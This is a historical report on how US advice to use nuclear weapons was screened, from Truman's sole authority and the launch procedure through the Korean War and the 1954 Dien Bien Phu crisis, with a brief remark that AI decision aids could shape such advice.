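# How governments screened advice to use nuclear weapons, and what AI advisers would change

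## Who can order nuclear use, and who advises on it?

In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. Many others advise on it, including the heads of the armed services, the secretaries of defense and state, the president's security staff and the commanders of wars abroad. Since US aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, senior advisers have several times urged a president to use nuclear weapons again, but no president has done so.

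That record has several causes. Presidents refused some proposals, and rival advisers, allied governments or changes in the fighting impeded others. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Wellerstein attributes much of the record to Harry Truman, who in this account came to see the bomb as a means of slaughtering civilians and believed that nobody should ever use it again. But advisers kept recommending nuclear use after Truman left office in January 1953, so the later cases need other explanations as well. In this report, screening means anything that stops, delays or alters a recommendation between the adviser and the order that would carry it out.

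### The president and the advisers

The US president alone may order nuclear use and needs no one's agreement, a rule called sole authority. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members of Congress, derives the rule from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, and no law obliges the president to consult anyone first. The secretary of defense does not have to agree either, though many people believe otherwise. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, published on the history website The President and the Bomb, explains that the US system has no "two-man rule" at the top.

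The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services and their chairman, advise the president but do not command forces. General Mark Milley, then the chairman, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the chain of command. The secretary of defense, a civilian, also advises the president and heads the department that would carry out the order. The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's forum for foreign and military policy and has its own staff. Theatre commanders, who direct the forces in one region, are closest to the fighting, so a request to use nuclear weapons may well start with them. They cannot order nuclear use unless a president has given them permission in advance.

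The National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952) recommended how these people should deal with one another. In its view, the question of nuclear use would not realistically arise unless the Joint Chiefs first judged use militarily desirable. Pressure for use from anyone else should therefore go to the Chiefs, who would give their reasons and describe in general terms how they planned to use the weapons. The president would then meet the Chiefs, the two secretaries and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the bombs. The secretary of state would address the political side. The study also recommended consulting congressional leaders if time allowed. It went to Truman in October 1952, but its advice was procedural and did not bind him or any later president.

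### How sole authority arose

Truman played a limited part in ordering the first atomic bombings. General Thomas Handy, the acting army chief of staff, issued the strike order on 25 July 1945, with the approval of George Marshall, the chief of staff, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. The order, reproduced in OSTI's *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)*, a US government history page, covered the first bomb and any later ones "as soon as made ready", so bombing Nagasaki required no second decision. Truman assented verbally but approved nothing in writing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described the president's part as "one of noninterference". A 1943 agreement also required British consent before the United States used the weapon against a third country.

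The army lost the authority to use the next bomb on its own on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki. Groves told Marshall that a third bomb would be ready to ship on 12 or 13 August, ahead of the original date of 24 August. Marshall wrote back that it was not to be released without the president's express authority, an instruction quoted in the title of the Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023). Truman told the cabinet the same day that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. That may have been only part of his reason. Knight-Boyle (2025) points out in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that a Japanese offer of surrender had arrived early that morning.

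The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 lets the president direct the Atomic Energy Commission to hand weapons over to the military for whatever use the president thinks national defense requires. People often cite the Act as the legal basis of the president's authority to order nuclear use, but according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, this clause concerns custody, meaning physical possession of the weapons, and does not mention the authority to use them. In practice, custody still determined who could use the early bombs, because they had no locks and whoever held one could set it off. Truman kept the stockpile with the Commission, apart from a handful of bombs that went to the military in 1951. In July 1948 he told the defense secretary, James Forrestal, that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one.

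In May 1948 there was still no written rule on who could order the use of nuclear weapons. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, asked for a ruling and listed, as one possibility, that the Joint Chiefs might act on their own initiative. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it. In September the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of NSC-30, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, which left the decision on atomic use to the "Chief Executive" "when he considers such decision to be required". NSC-30 opposed setting any limits in advance, on the grounds that even a suggestion of one might provoke a Soviet attack if Moscow heard of it. Truman wanted sole authority so that he could hold the weapon back, but the rule as written leaves the president free to use it or not.

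On 30 November 1950, while explaining remarks about the Korean War, the White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorize use of the bomb, though no such law existed. The NSC's staff repeated the error in their 1952 study. *The President and the Bomb* finds that the policy under Truman rested entirely on guidance and directives, and that the constitutional argument now usually given for the president's sole authority came later.

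Members of Congress have tried to amend the rule, which looks easy to change because it was made by directive. One 2025 bill would require congressional approval for a nuclear first strike. Another would require the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that an order for such a strike was valid and legal. Knight-Boyle sees problems with both bills. Limiting a commander in chief in the middle of a war may be unconstitutional, officials would have to argue over where first use ends and a response to imminent attack begins, and certification would in practice give an unelected official a veto. The Iran war has revived the dispute. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue that President Trump shows psychological characteristics that could lead to unwise nuclear use, and they call on Congress and senior officials to prevent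 it.

### How a launch order passes today

Cold War planners rebuilt the system for speed. A missile launched from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that time. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to review the information and decide, after allowing for the time needed to detect the attack and transmit orders.

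In rough outline, the US procedure for an incoming attack begins when satellites detect the heat of the launch. Warning crews at Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, and at the joint US-Canadian air defense command judge how far to trust the signal. They then bring in more and more senior people until the president joins an emergency conference, where the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other officers describe the attack and the choices. If they start discussing a nuclear strike, the Pentagon's command center convenes a formal decision conference. A military aide who is always near the president carries the "football", a case that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president can pick one of these options, ask for another, or wait.

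To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code confirms the president's identity but doesn't unlock the weapons. The command center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. Launch crews check the message against codes in their own safes, then use other codes in the message to unlock the missiles. Land-based missiles could launch two minutes after the order arrives, submarines would need about fifteen, and no missile can be recalled after launch.

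A president could also begin the process without any warning of attack. The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from those in which the president wakes the military. The order would follow much the same path in both, but when the president wakes the military, the officers who receive the order have time to ask why, because no incoming attack limits their time to respond.

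### Where a recommendation can stop

A proposal to use nuclear weapons can fail during drafting, on its way to the leader, when the leader decides, or when the forces are supposed to carry it out.

Planners draft options for nuclear strikes long before a crisis. The president issues general guidance, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more specific instructions, and planners match weapons to targets. Lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict, which requires an attack to be necessary, to distinguish military targets from civilians, and to cause only proportionate harm. In a crisis, planners can put together a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly. A new strike with hundreds of weapons would take more time than they had, which rules out advice to launch a large strike that hasn't already been planned.

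As a theatre commander's request to use nuclear weapons goes up to the president, the Joint Chiefs can decline to endorse it and the secretary of state can object on political grounds. The 1952 procedure gave each of them a hearing, but no law requires one, so this check depends on the president's willingness to listen. An adviser with direct access to the president may be able to bypass it.

Sole authority matters most when the leader decides. The president can prevent nuclear use by refusing, except where commanders have been given permission in advance, but if the president approves it, no one of equal standing has to agree.

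Experts disagree about how much screening remains after the order. Military law obliges officers to obey lawful orders and to disobey unlawful ones. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were involved. He could not imagine the officers at the command center simply going along with an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more probably lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Crews in underground bunkers do very little screening, since they do not know why an order has come and presume that it is lawful. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews' votes are enough to launch, so the missiles would still go if six officers refused.

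Greg Weaver, a former senior planner on the Joint Staff, worries little about a president ordering a nuclear strike out of the blue, but he sees far less protection against one who behaves erratically during a war, when a strike is easier to justify legally. The wartime risk is more relevant to this report because advice to use nuclear weapons has come during wars and crises.

Not every filter operates every time. During a missile attack, planners have already drafted the options and advice reaches the president only through a conference call, which leaves nearly all the screening to the president. When the president is the one pushing for use, the proposal does not pass up through advisers.

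### Recommending, requesting authority, planning and deploying

In the historical cases, presidents faced several different kinds of proposal. An adviser might recommend using nuclear weapons in a conflict that was under way or about to start. A commander might ask for authority in advance, which required the president to decide about a situation that might never arise. Such permission is called predelegation. NSC-30 warned against advance decisions of any kind, on the ground that "a prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster", but Dwight Eisenhower later granted some predelegation.

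Planning commits the president to much less. NSC-30 directed the armed forces to prepare for atomic war, but the same conclusions advised against deciding whether to wage one. Planning continues today. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) published testimony in which Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that the department was increasing the nuclear options available to the president, which is not the same as advising him to use them.

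Authority to move nuclear weapons is separate from authority to use them. In 1950 Truman approved sending bomb components, without their nuclear cores, to overseas bases, but this approval did not authorize their use. Two years later he endorsed the principles in *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (Lay, 1952), a memorandum from the NSC's executive secretary, under which the president would decide on "preparatory deployment" and use separately.

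Planning, deployment and use can be hard to separate in practice. In the summer of 1945, the plan to use the bomb went ahead because nobody interrupted it, and keeping a bomb at a forward base gives leaders one less occasion to reconsider. A count of how often advisers recommended nuclear use should leave out plans and deployments, though anyone judging how close a crisis came to nuclear war has to include them.

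Software can now contribute to the drafting and the advice. An AI decision aid is software that sorts information, drafts options or recommends actions while a person makes the decision. A language model is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and drafts assessments in ordinary language. It becomes a decision aid when, for example, a staff officer asks it to compare two courses of action. Under sole authority, neither can order a launch, but either could influence the paper given to the person who can.

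## How was the pressure to use atomic weapons in Korea contained?

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to defend the South. The United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had tested its first ten months earlier and had no reliable way of retaliating against American cities. Over the next three years, American officers and officials raised the use of atomic weapons many times. Most of their proposals never reached the president. Two that did, in 1951 and 1953, were approved on conditions that were never met.

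*Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman, 1988) recounts that on the first evening of the war, Truman asked Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief, whether American planes could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said they could, with atomic bombs. Truman ordered plans in case the Soviet Union entered the war, and nobody in the room objected. On 7 July the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) proposed asking the United Nations to approve use of the bomb, but Truman declined to make such an open threat. Two days later the Joint Chiefs set aside a suggestion from their chairman, Omar Bradley, to make atomic weapons available to General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the war from Tokyo, because they doubted MacArthur's judgment and did not want to use the bomb where it was unlikely to be decisive.

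At the end of July, with American troops confined to a corner of the peninsula, the Chiefs proposed sending ten atomic-capable bombers to Guam with bomb parts but no nuclear cores. The defense secretary met the president's yacht on a Sunday afternoon and got Truman's approval. Truman's advisers thought this was too personal a way to make such decisions. They proposed a special committee of the National Security Council, made up of the secretaries of state and defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Truman set it up in August.

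### The press conference of 30 November 1950

In late November China attacked with a large force and drove the United Nations army back from the Chinese border. MacArthur's divisions were about 30 percent short of men, and the United States had one combat-ready division left at home. A senior army planner recommended that MacArthur withdraw from Korea as soon as possible, according to the official army history, reprinted as Korean War Online's *The Brink of Disaster*.

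Truman met the press on 30 November and promised to take whatever steps the military situation required. A reporter asked whether that included the atomic bomb. According to the transcript, Truman's *The President's News Conference* (1950), he answered that it included "every weapon that we have" and that there had always been "active consideration of its use". He added that he did not want to see it used, because it killed innocent men, women and children. Asked about targets, he said the military people would have to decide, and that the field commander "will have charge of the use of the weapons, as he always has". Taken literally, this gave MacArthur, the field commander, a power he had never held.

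The White House corrected him the same day, in the statement that wrongly cited a law reserving the decision to the president. It said the commander would have charge only of "tactical delivery", and only after the president had authorized use. According to a press report in the newspaper archive Papers Past, an official spokesman added that the Atomic Energy Commission held the bombs and that MacArthur would not make the final decision.

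Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington in December 1950. He wanted a written promise that Truman would consult Britain before using the bomb. *How the Korean War Put Presidents in Charge of Nuclear Weapons* (Jang, 2018) reports that he got only a verbal one. The public communiqué stated only Truman's "desire" to keep him informed. Dingman counts British pressure as one reason for restraint that month, though not necessarily the deciding one.

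Military judgment probably mattered more. Once large Chinese forces were in Korea, the Pentagon's planners saw defense as the only logical use for the bomb there. The Chiefs therefore recommended telling Attlee that the United States had "no intention" of using it unless it had to protect an evacuation or prevent a "major military disaster". Curtis LeMay, whose Strategic Air Command would have flown the missions, also opposed using the bomb in Korea. State Department officials had considered the idea in mid-November and rejected it. They expected it to split the United Nations, reduce respect for the United States in Asia and perhaps bring war with China, and they thought the military gain would be too small to outweigh this harm.

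Some civilians disagreed. In January 1951 Stuart Symington, who headed the government's mobilization planning board, told the National Security Council that the bomb was America's "political ace". Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, called it a "political liability" and said that threatening to use it would "frighten our allies to death" without worrying the Soviets.

### Did MacArthur ask for 34 bombs?

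Jang writes that in December 1950 MacArthur urged Washington to consider nuclear warfare, asked for discretion as commander to use atomic bombs, and requested 34 of them, mainly for specific targets. In many accounts of the war, this is when MacArthur demanded the bomb and Truman refused.

Dingman's account of the same month is hard to reconcile with that. J. Lawton Collins, the army chief of staff, flew to Tokyo early in December and found MacArthur guardedly optimistic. MacArthur had discussed atomic targets in China with his staff, but he now advised putting off any nuclear decision. Dingman takes this from the diary of an air force general, George Stratemeyer, and does not mention a list of 34 bombs. Acheson remembered Collins's report differently. According to Acheson's memoirs, Collins reported that MacArthur thought atomic weapons might be needed unless there was a ceasefire or Washington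 allowed air attacks on China and a naval blockade.

MacArthur may have supplied the list because Collins asked for one. Wikipedia's *Douglas MacArthur*, a weak source for a disputed point, says that Collins later asked MacArthur for a list of targets in the Soviet Union in case it entered the war. If the figure of 34 bombs comes from that exchange, MacArthur was supplying a contingency plan that his superiors had ordered, and the number alone is not evidence that he wanted to carry out the plan.

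MacArthur's later statements do not settle whether he advised using nuclear weapons in Korea. He told Congress in 1951 that he had never recommended it, and in 1960 he disputed Truman's claim that he had. Yet in a 1954 interview, published after his death, he said he had wanted to drop atomic bombs on enemy bases. According to a caption in AP's *US Korea The Nuclear Option*, he told journalists after the war that he had a plan to drop between 30 and 50 atomic bombs.

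MacArthur's formal proposals at the time are better evidence. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Schnabel and Watson, 1998), the Chiefs' official history, describes four measures he proposed on 30 December for retaliating against China: a blockade, naval and air bombardment, the use of Chinese Nationalist troops in Korea, and freedom for the Nationalists to attack the mainland. None specifically involved atomic weapons. The Chiefs replied that Washington would probably authorize attacks on China only if the Chinese attacked American forces outside Korea. By Dingman's account, MacArthur refused in late January even to consider moving atomic weapons forward to cover a retreat.

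The evidence that MacArthur pressed to use atomic weapons is stronger for March 1951, when, according to Jang, he asked permission to drop atomic bombs on enemy airfields. The proposal alarmed the Joint Chiefs and the State Department, and Truman and his senior advisers decided against it.

### The nine bombs of April 1951

Early in April, United Nations troops were crossing the 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas, and the Chinese seemed to be preparing a large offensive. Washington had reports that Soviet divisions were moving into Manchuria, in northeastern China. On 5 April the Chiefs asked for authority to retaliate with nuclear weapons if China sent large new forces into Korea or Chinese bombers attacked American troops. Jang reports that Truman approved. Dingman describes a narrower order that would have let MacArthur strike air bases in Manchuria and Shantung after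 a "major attack" from outside Korea.

On the afternoon of 6 April Truman called in Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which still had custody of the bombs. He described enemy planes parked wingtip to wingtip in Manchuria, Soviet submarines massed at Vladivostok and a Soviet force moving south on Sakhalin. He wanted to send complete atomic weapons across the Pacific. Dean needed to know whether releasing them meant the air force could drop them. Truman said it did not, that he would not waste the bombs on the Korean peninsula, and that he would consult the special committee before any decision on use. This convinced Dean, who telephoned Vandenberg to arrange the transfer of nine bombs.

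Custody therefore gave a civilian official the chance to extract a promise, but it delayed the transfer by no more than a few hours. Truman's account was also much more alarming than the intelligence reaching Washington. Dingman found no mention of an enemy buildup in the daily intelligence memoranda sent to the president that week. Dean insisted on telling Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, as the law required, though Truman would have preferred not to. By 10 April eighteen legislators knew about the bombs.

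The Chiefs, meanwhile, withheld the new authority from MacArthur. Truman and Acheson had approved the order for retaliatory strikes, but Bradley held it back. The air force also stopped the bombers at Guam instead of sending them on to Okinawa, and kept the strike commander at headquarters in Nebraska.

Truman was by then preparing to dismiss MacArthur, who had publicly threatened China with a wider war while Washington was drafting an offer of ceasefire talks. On 5 April the Republican leader in the House read out a letter in which MacArthur wrote that there was "no substitute for victory". The Chiefs were at first reluctant to see him dismissed. Dingman argues that the nuclear deployment helped to change their minds, because it showed that Truman objected to MacArthur's public statements and not to the strategy behind them. It also let Bradley argue to his colleagues that if atomic operations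 might be coming, Washington had to have complete trust in the commander in the field. The Chiefs agreed on 8 April to support the dismissal, and Truman announced it two days later.

Historians differ on how far nuclear weapons explain MacArthur's dismissal. Schnabel and Watson attribute it to his months of public disagreement with the president's policy, ending in disobedience, and they record that Truman's civilian and military advisers supported it unanimously. History News Network's *Why Did Truman Really Fire MacArthur?* argues that the real reason lies in the history of nuclear weapons in the war. The two explanations are compatible, since MacArthur's disobedience mattered more once the bombs were on their way. But the dismissal is a poor example of presidential restraint, because Truman won the Joint Chiefs' support for it partly by moving closer to using nuclear weapons than he ever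 had in Korea.

General Matthew Ridgway, MacArthur's successor, received the order that Bradley had withheld. According to Dingman, it gave him qualified authority to launch atomic strikes in response to a major air attack from outside Korea. This authority is hard to reconcile with Truman's promise to consult the committee first, and an attack would have forced someone to choose between the two. The Chinese launched their largest ground offensive of the war that spring, but no air attack came from outside Korea. The bombers and their weapons returned to the United States in late June.

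### The Agreed Concepts of 1952

In September 1952 Truman approved the Agreed Concepts, the statement of principles that Lay circulated for the National Security Council. This gave the special committee a standing role, since the president would want its advice before deciding on production goals, deployment or use.

The companion National Security Council staff study of June 1952 left the military case to the Chiefs and the political case to the secretary of state, but conceded that the two were "often inextricably interrelated". Under its procedure, a military case for the bomb, like the one the defense secretary made on a dock in July 1950, was no longer supposed to reach the president without a political opinion beside it.

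The same statement weakened the check Dean had exercised. It recommended that the Defense Department hold all atomic weapons stored abroad, and as many at home as it needed to be ready for war. A president could then use those bombs without first asking the Commission to release them.

### Eisenhower presses, the generals hesitate

Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953 with the front lines static and the truce talks deadlocked over whether to send prisoners home against their will. In February General Mark Clark, now the commander in Korea, asked the Chiefs to send atomic bombs and bombers back across the Pacific and to give him conditional authority like Ridgway's. They refused both requests and concealed from him that there were no complete nuclear weapons near his command.

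Eisenhower, the new president, was more interested in using atomic weapons than the Chiefs were. He raised the subject himself, according to the National Security Council's minutes for 31 March 1953. He admitted that Korea had few good targets, but thought using the bomb would be worthwhile if it brought a substantial victory and an advance to the "waist", the narrow part of the peninsula north of the front. When a civilian consultant proposed using "a couple of atomic weapons", Eisenhower said that perhaps they should, but that the effect on America's allies would be very serious. He and John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, though Dulles accepted that world opinion ruled out using the bomb for the time being.

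Two days later the National Security Council's planners circulated NSC 147, *Analysis of Possible Courses of Action in Korea* (1953), which set out six courses. Course A would continue the war at its existing level, B would step up ground operations, and C would add an offensive to the peninsula's waist. Courses D, E and F would extend the war to China with air attacks and a blockade, and F aimed to defeat most of the communist forces and unify Korea. All except A permitted atomic weapons without requiring them. The existing rule allowed their use only to prevent a "military disaster", and only with the president's approval. That rule was close to what the Chiefs had wanted to tell Attlee in 1950.

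The planners listed arguments for and against using atomic weapons. They would remove threats to the army in Korea faster and more cheaply than conventional weapons, and might deter Moscow. But any worthwhile strategic use would mean attacking targets outside Korea, and indecisive use could make the bomb less feared. The United Nations force was also a better target for atomic weapons than the enemy was, because it depended on the ports of Pusan and Inchon.

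The Chiefs took no position on which course to follow. On 8 April Bradley told the Council that the best solution might be "to drag our feet". According to the National Security Council's minutes for 6 May 1953, he explained that the Chiefs had deliberately avoided a choice because they thought it wrong to pick a military course before the Council had settled the national objective, and because people too often accused them of interfering in political decisions. At the same meeting Eisenhower asked whether four North Korean airfields might be suitable for testing the effectiveness of an atomic bomb. He had come to see the bomb as "simply another weapon in our arsenal". Bradley doubted that any of the fields was a useful target.

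Dingman says the delay also arose because the services disagreed about what the bomb could do. Air force and navy staff thought atomic bombing alone might force China to accept terms, while Collins insisted that only a combined land, sea and air campaign would work.

Eisenhower raised the use of atomic weapons again a week later, according to the National Security Council's minutes for 13 May 1953. He suggested that using them against Chinese troops dug into the hills might be cheaper than shipping conventional shells across the Pacific. General John Hull, sitting in for Bradley, replied that bombs designed to penetrate the ground had produced an effect like an earthquake in tests in Nevada, but might not destroy enough to justify their use. His objection applied only to targets inside Korea. He said the military were "most anxious" to use atomic weapons, in considerable numbers, for operations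 outside it.

The political advice at this meeting did little to slow the Council down. Walter Bedell Smith, standing in for Dulles, warned that attacking China would probably bring in the Soviet Union and that some allies might withdraw their troops. Even so, he thought a quick success would win most of them back and the boldest course was probably the best. Eisenhower asked what that course would do to NATO. Smith said the alliance would probably fall apart for a time. The president answered that the United States desperately needed its European allies. The Council then told the Chiefs to name the course they preferred.

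### The recommendation of May 1953

The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied in a memorandum to the defense secretary that every course except A, and possibly B, would require atomic weapons. They advised against going beyond B without deciding at the same time to use these weapons on a scale large enough to ensure success. If the truce talks failed and the president chose to widen the war, they recommended combining D, E and F, with "extensive strategical and tactical use of atomic bombs". They warned that this might lead to a long war with China, a war with the Soviet Union in Asia, or a global war. The first necessary step they listed was to obtain the president's authority to use atomic weapons.

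The government's senior military advisers did make this recommendation, but with many conditions. Dingman credits Collins with adding so many that the paper nearly ruled out tactical use. The requirement for large numbers of weapons also excluded the small strikes that had attracted Eisenhower, such as a single bomb on an airfield.

The National Security Council took up the plan on 20 May 1953. Dulles was abroad, and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, whom the 1952 procedure would have included, is not listed as present. According to the minutes, Eisenhower's "one great anxiety" was that Soviet aircraft would attack the almost undefended cities of Japan. Collins told him that there was no clear answer to it. Eisenhower did not reject the plan. He wanted everything ready before the operation began, so that the Soviets would have less time to intervene, and he wanted to start quietly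 raising the idea with allied governments. The Council agreed that if conditions called for "more positive action in Korea", it should adopt the Chiefs' course "as a general guide". It then put off further discussion until other studies were finished.

Those conditions did not arise. China had accepted part of the American position on prisoners at the end of March. Early in June the communist negotiators agreed to some of the latest American terms and offered to bargain over the rest, and the two sides signed an armistice on 27 July. The plan needed about a year of preparation, and Eisenhower had spoken of being ready by May 1954, so the war ended long before he would have had to decide whether to give the order.

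Dingman's evidence counts against Dulles's 1956 claim that a nuclear warning had brought China to terms. Dulles told the Indian prime minister, who could be expected to pass it on to Beijing, only that the United States would probably make a stronger military effort if the talks failed, and that the fighting might spread. Eisenhower approved sending complete weapons overseas on 20 June 1953, but nobody acted on this before the armistice, and no American nuclear weapon was within usable distance of Korea when the fighting stopped.

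The Chiefs kept their plan in case the communists broke the truce. They again proposed large-scale atomic air operations against China, Manchuria and Korea. The State Department replied that it could not usefully assess the political consequences until it knew the location and type of the targets.

In 1950 the Joint Chiefs were the main filter. They kept the bomb from MacArthur in July and confined it to a last resort in December, and the State Department also objected to its use. If Jang is right about March 1951, Truman and his advisers then turned down a direct request. In April, however, the Chiefs asked for conditional authority to use the bomb, and Truman granted it. No strike followed because the air attack that would have triggered one never came. In 1953 the Chiefs had one request to screen, from Clark in February, and they did not approve it. Eisenhower did not have to decide whether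 to use nuclear weapons, because the Chiefs' recommendation applied only if the truce talks failed. He had serious reservations about Japan and the allies, but he had accepted the plan as a guide, and the record does not show what he would have done if the talks had collapsed.

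## How did Eisenhower answer calls for nuclear use in Indochina and the Taiwan Strait?

After the Korean armistice of July 1953, the Eisenhower administration made nuclear weapons part of its ordinary war plans. In October it adopted a policy paper, NSC 162/2, under which the United States would treat them in a war "as available for use as other munitions". This was partly to save money, since relying on nuclear weapons would let the United States bring troops home from Asia. According to *Targeting China* (Jones, 2008), the military acted on the paper in November, when General Nathan Twining, the air force chief of staff, told Curtis LeMay to start planning nuclear attacks on China in case it moved against Taiwan or Indochina. Twining assured LeMay that the use of as many weapons as the plan required "will be authorized", although only the president could authorize it.

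Eisenhower at first talked in similar terms. In December Admiral Arthur Radford, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed answering any new communist attack in Korea with a massive atomic air strike. Eisenhower agreed that the United States should hit China hard, including Beijing. Dulles objected that an all-out war with China would isolate the United States from its allies and might bring in the Soviet Union. Eisenhower and Dulles persuaded the National Security Council that the country would need allied support in such a war. The Chiefs then told LeMay's planners to limit the number of strikes and to choose targets connected with the area under attack. The planners were impatient with these limits because they wanted to destroy China's military industry altogether.

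### Radford sounds out the Chiefs

In Indochina, France was using American money and equipment to fight the Viet Minh, a communist-led movement for Vietnamese independence. In November 1953 French paratroopers occupied Dien Bien Phu, a remote valley near the border with Laos, where they depended on an airstrip for supplies. The Viet Minh hauled artillery into the surrounding hills, attacked on 13 March 1954 and put the airstrip out of action the next day.

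General Paul Ely, the chairman of the French chiefs of staff, came to Washington that month to explain how bad the position was. American and French officers in Saigon had drawn up a plan, Operation Vulture, for American aircraft to bomb the Viet Minh around the valley. *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a recent history of the presidency, gives both men's accounts of what Radford told Ely about the plan. Ely remembered Radford firmly backing it and assuring him that the president would agree. Radford insisted he had meant only that the aircraft could be there in two days if Eisenhower approved. They had talked without an interpreter, and neither was fluent in the other's language. But both wanted the operation, and Radford may well have been content with the impression he left.

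On 31 March Radford called the service chiefs together and asked whether they should recommend an immediate offer of American air support. Matthew Ridgway, the army chief of staff, who had taken over from MacArthur in Korea, answered with an emphatic no. Two days later he wrote in *Memorandum by Chief of Staff, United States Army (Ridgway)* that Radford had acted "apparently on his own authority".

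Ridgway's first reason was that the Chiefs did not make foreign policy and should not advocate one unless the president or the defense secretary asked for their advice. Otherwise they would end up in politics. Bradley had made much the same argument in 1953, when the Chiefs declined to pick a course in Korea. Ridgway's military reasons were that the United States could achieve too little at Dien Bien Phu to justify the liability it would take on, and that the battle would not decide the war either way. He also argued that intervention would greatly increase the risk of a general war, for which the country would first have to prepare.

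Radford tried again the next evening, asking what the Chiefs would say if the proper authority did ask them. On the morning of 2 April he returned with a written question that he said came from the defense secretary. This met Ridgway's procedural objection, but Ridgway still said no. Shepherd, the head of the Marine Corps, agreed with him. In *Memorandum by the Commandant of the United States Marine Corps (Shepherd)* (1954), he called air intervention "an unprofitable adventure" because the guerrillas were not exposed at any point that mattered. He expected it to end in either an admission of failure or the sending of ground troops. Admiral Robert Carney, the navy chief, took much the same position as Ridgway.

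Only the air force was willing, and it set conditions. In *Memorandum by the Chief of Staff, United States Air Force (Twining)*, Twining (1954) gave a "qualified 'Yes'", provided that France put its air and naval forces under American command, let Americans lead the training and use of troops, and granted true sovereignty to Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. France was unlikely to accept all these conditions while the garrison still held.

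None of Radford's questions mentioned atomic weapons. The Chiefs were voting on whether to enter the war. By advising against intervention, they indirectly screened out nuclear use, which would have required intervening first.

### The army's atomic study

Meanwhile, some of Ridgway's own staff were proposing to use the bomb. On 25 March, the army's planning division finished a study of how atomic weapons could save the garrison, Spector (1985) recounts in *The Question of Intervention*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. Aircraft could bomb the besiegers, their supply bases, or ground that the French had deliberately abandoned to them. A second study, dated 8 April, contained a tentative plan for navy carrier aircraft to drop one to six 31-kiloton bombs in daylight, each with about twice the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

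The planners thought this could turn the whole war in France's favor. If it happened before the Geneva conference on Indochina, due to open in late April, they wrote, "that conference might never be held". They recognized that the Soviet Union or China might retaliate, and suggested putting French markings on the aircraft to reduce the risk.

The head of the planning division approved the studies and sent them to the other sections of the army staff, which objected sharply. The intelligence chief pointed out that the hills gave the Viet Minh excellent cover and that their guns were widely dispersed. Air force analysts, working separately, found few if any suitable targets in Indochina and warned of a serious risk of all-out war. The army's psychological warfare office rejected the idea of disguising the American role, since the world would blame the United States for any nuclear strike. It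 expected the bombing to alienate India, Burma and Indonesia and to give China a justification for entering the war. It judged that the harm to America's reputation would outweigh the loss of Dien Bien Phu.

Ridgway and his operations chief, James Gavin, ordered the studies shelved. Ridgway then had the staff examine the consequences of any military action in Vietnam, and this time the planners concluded that every form of action would be a mistake. Sending ground troops would mean calling up nine National Guard divisions, which would need seven to nine months to become fully effective. In April the army told the National Security Council that air and naval forces could not win the war alone, even with tactical nuclear weapons. Replacing the French would take the equivalent of seven American divisions, or twelve if China entered the war.

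The army also stood to benefit from this conclusion. The administration's new strategy left little room for ground forces, and a war won by bombers would have strengthened the case for cutting them further. Gavin remembered gossip in Washington that the army opposed intervention because it was not fit to fight. But the intelligence officers' point about targets did not depend on any service's budget, and the air force's own analysts agreed with it.

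Ridgway was also not opposed to a larger war in principle. In *Memorandum by the Chief of Staff, United States Army (Ridgway)*, dated 6 April, Ridgway (1954) called fighting in Indochina a "dangerous strategic diversion" because the Viet Minh got their strength from China. He wrote that if the government decided it had to fight to keep Indochina, it should begin to mobilize, line up as many allies as it could, and tell China that it would destroy the sources of Viet Minh power unless Chinese aid stopped. Ridgway later explained that he did not want a war with China and wanted only to show how large a decision the country faced. The joint planning committee took the memorandum more literally and complained that it was inconsistent with existing policy.

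### The conditions on intervention

Eisenhower had set his terms before Radford approached the Chiefs. On 25 March he told the National Security Council that he would intervene only if Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia asked for help, the United Nations approved, other nations took part and Congress consented.

On 3 April Dulles and Radford met eight congressional leaders, who were skeptical, particularly after Radford admitted that the other Chiefs did not support him. The leaders would back action only if Britain and other allies joined. Ridgway had wanted to keep the Chiefs out of politics, but their dissent helped turn Congress against the plan.

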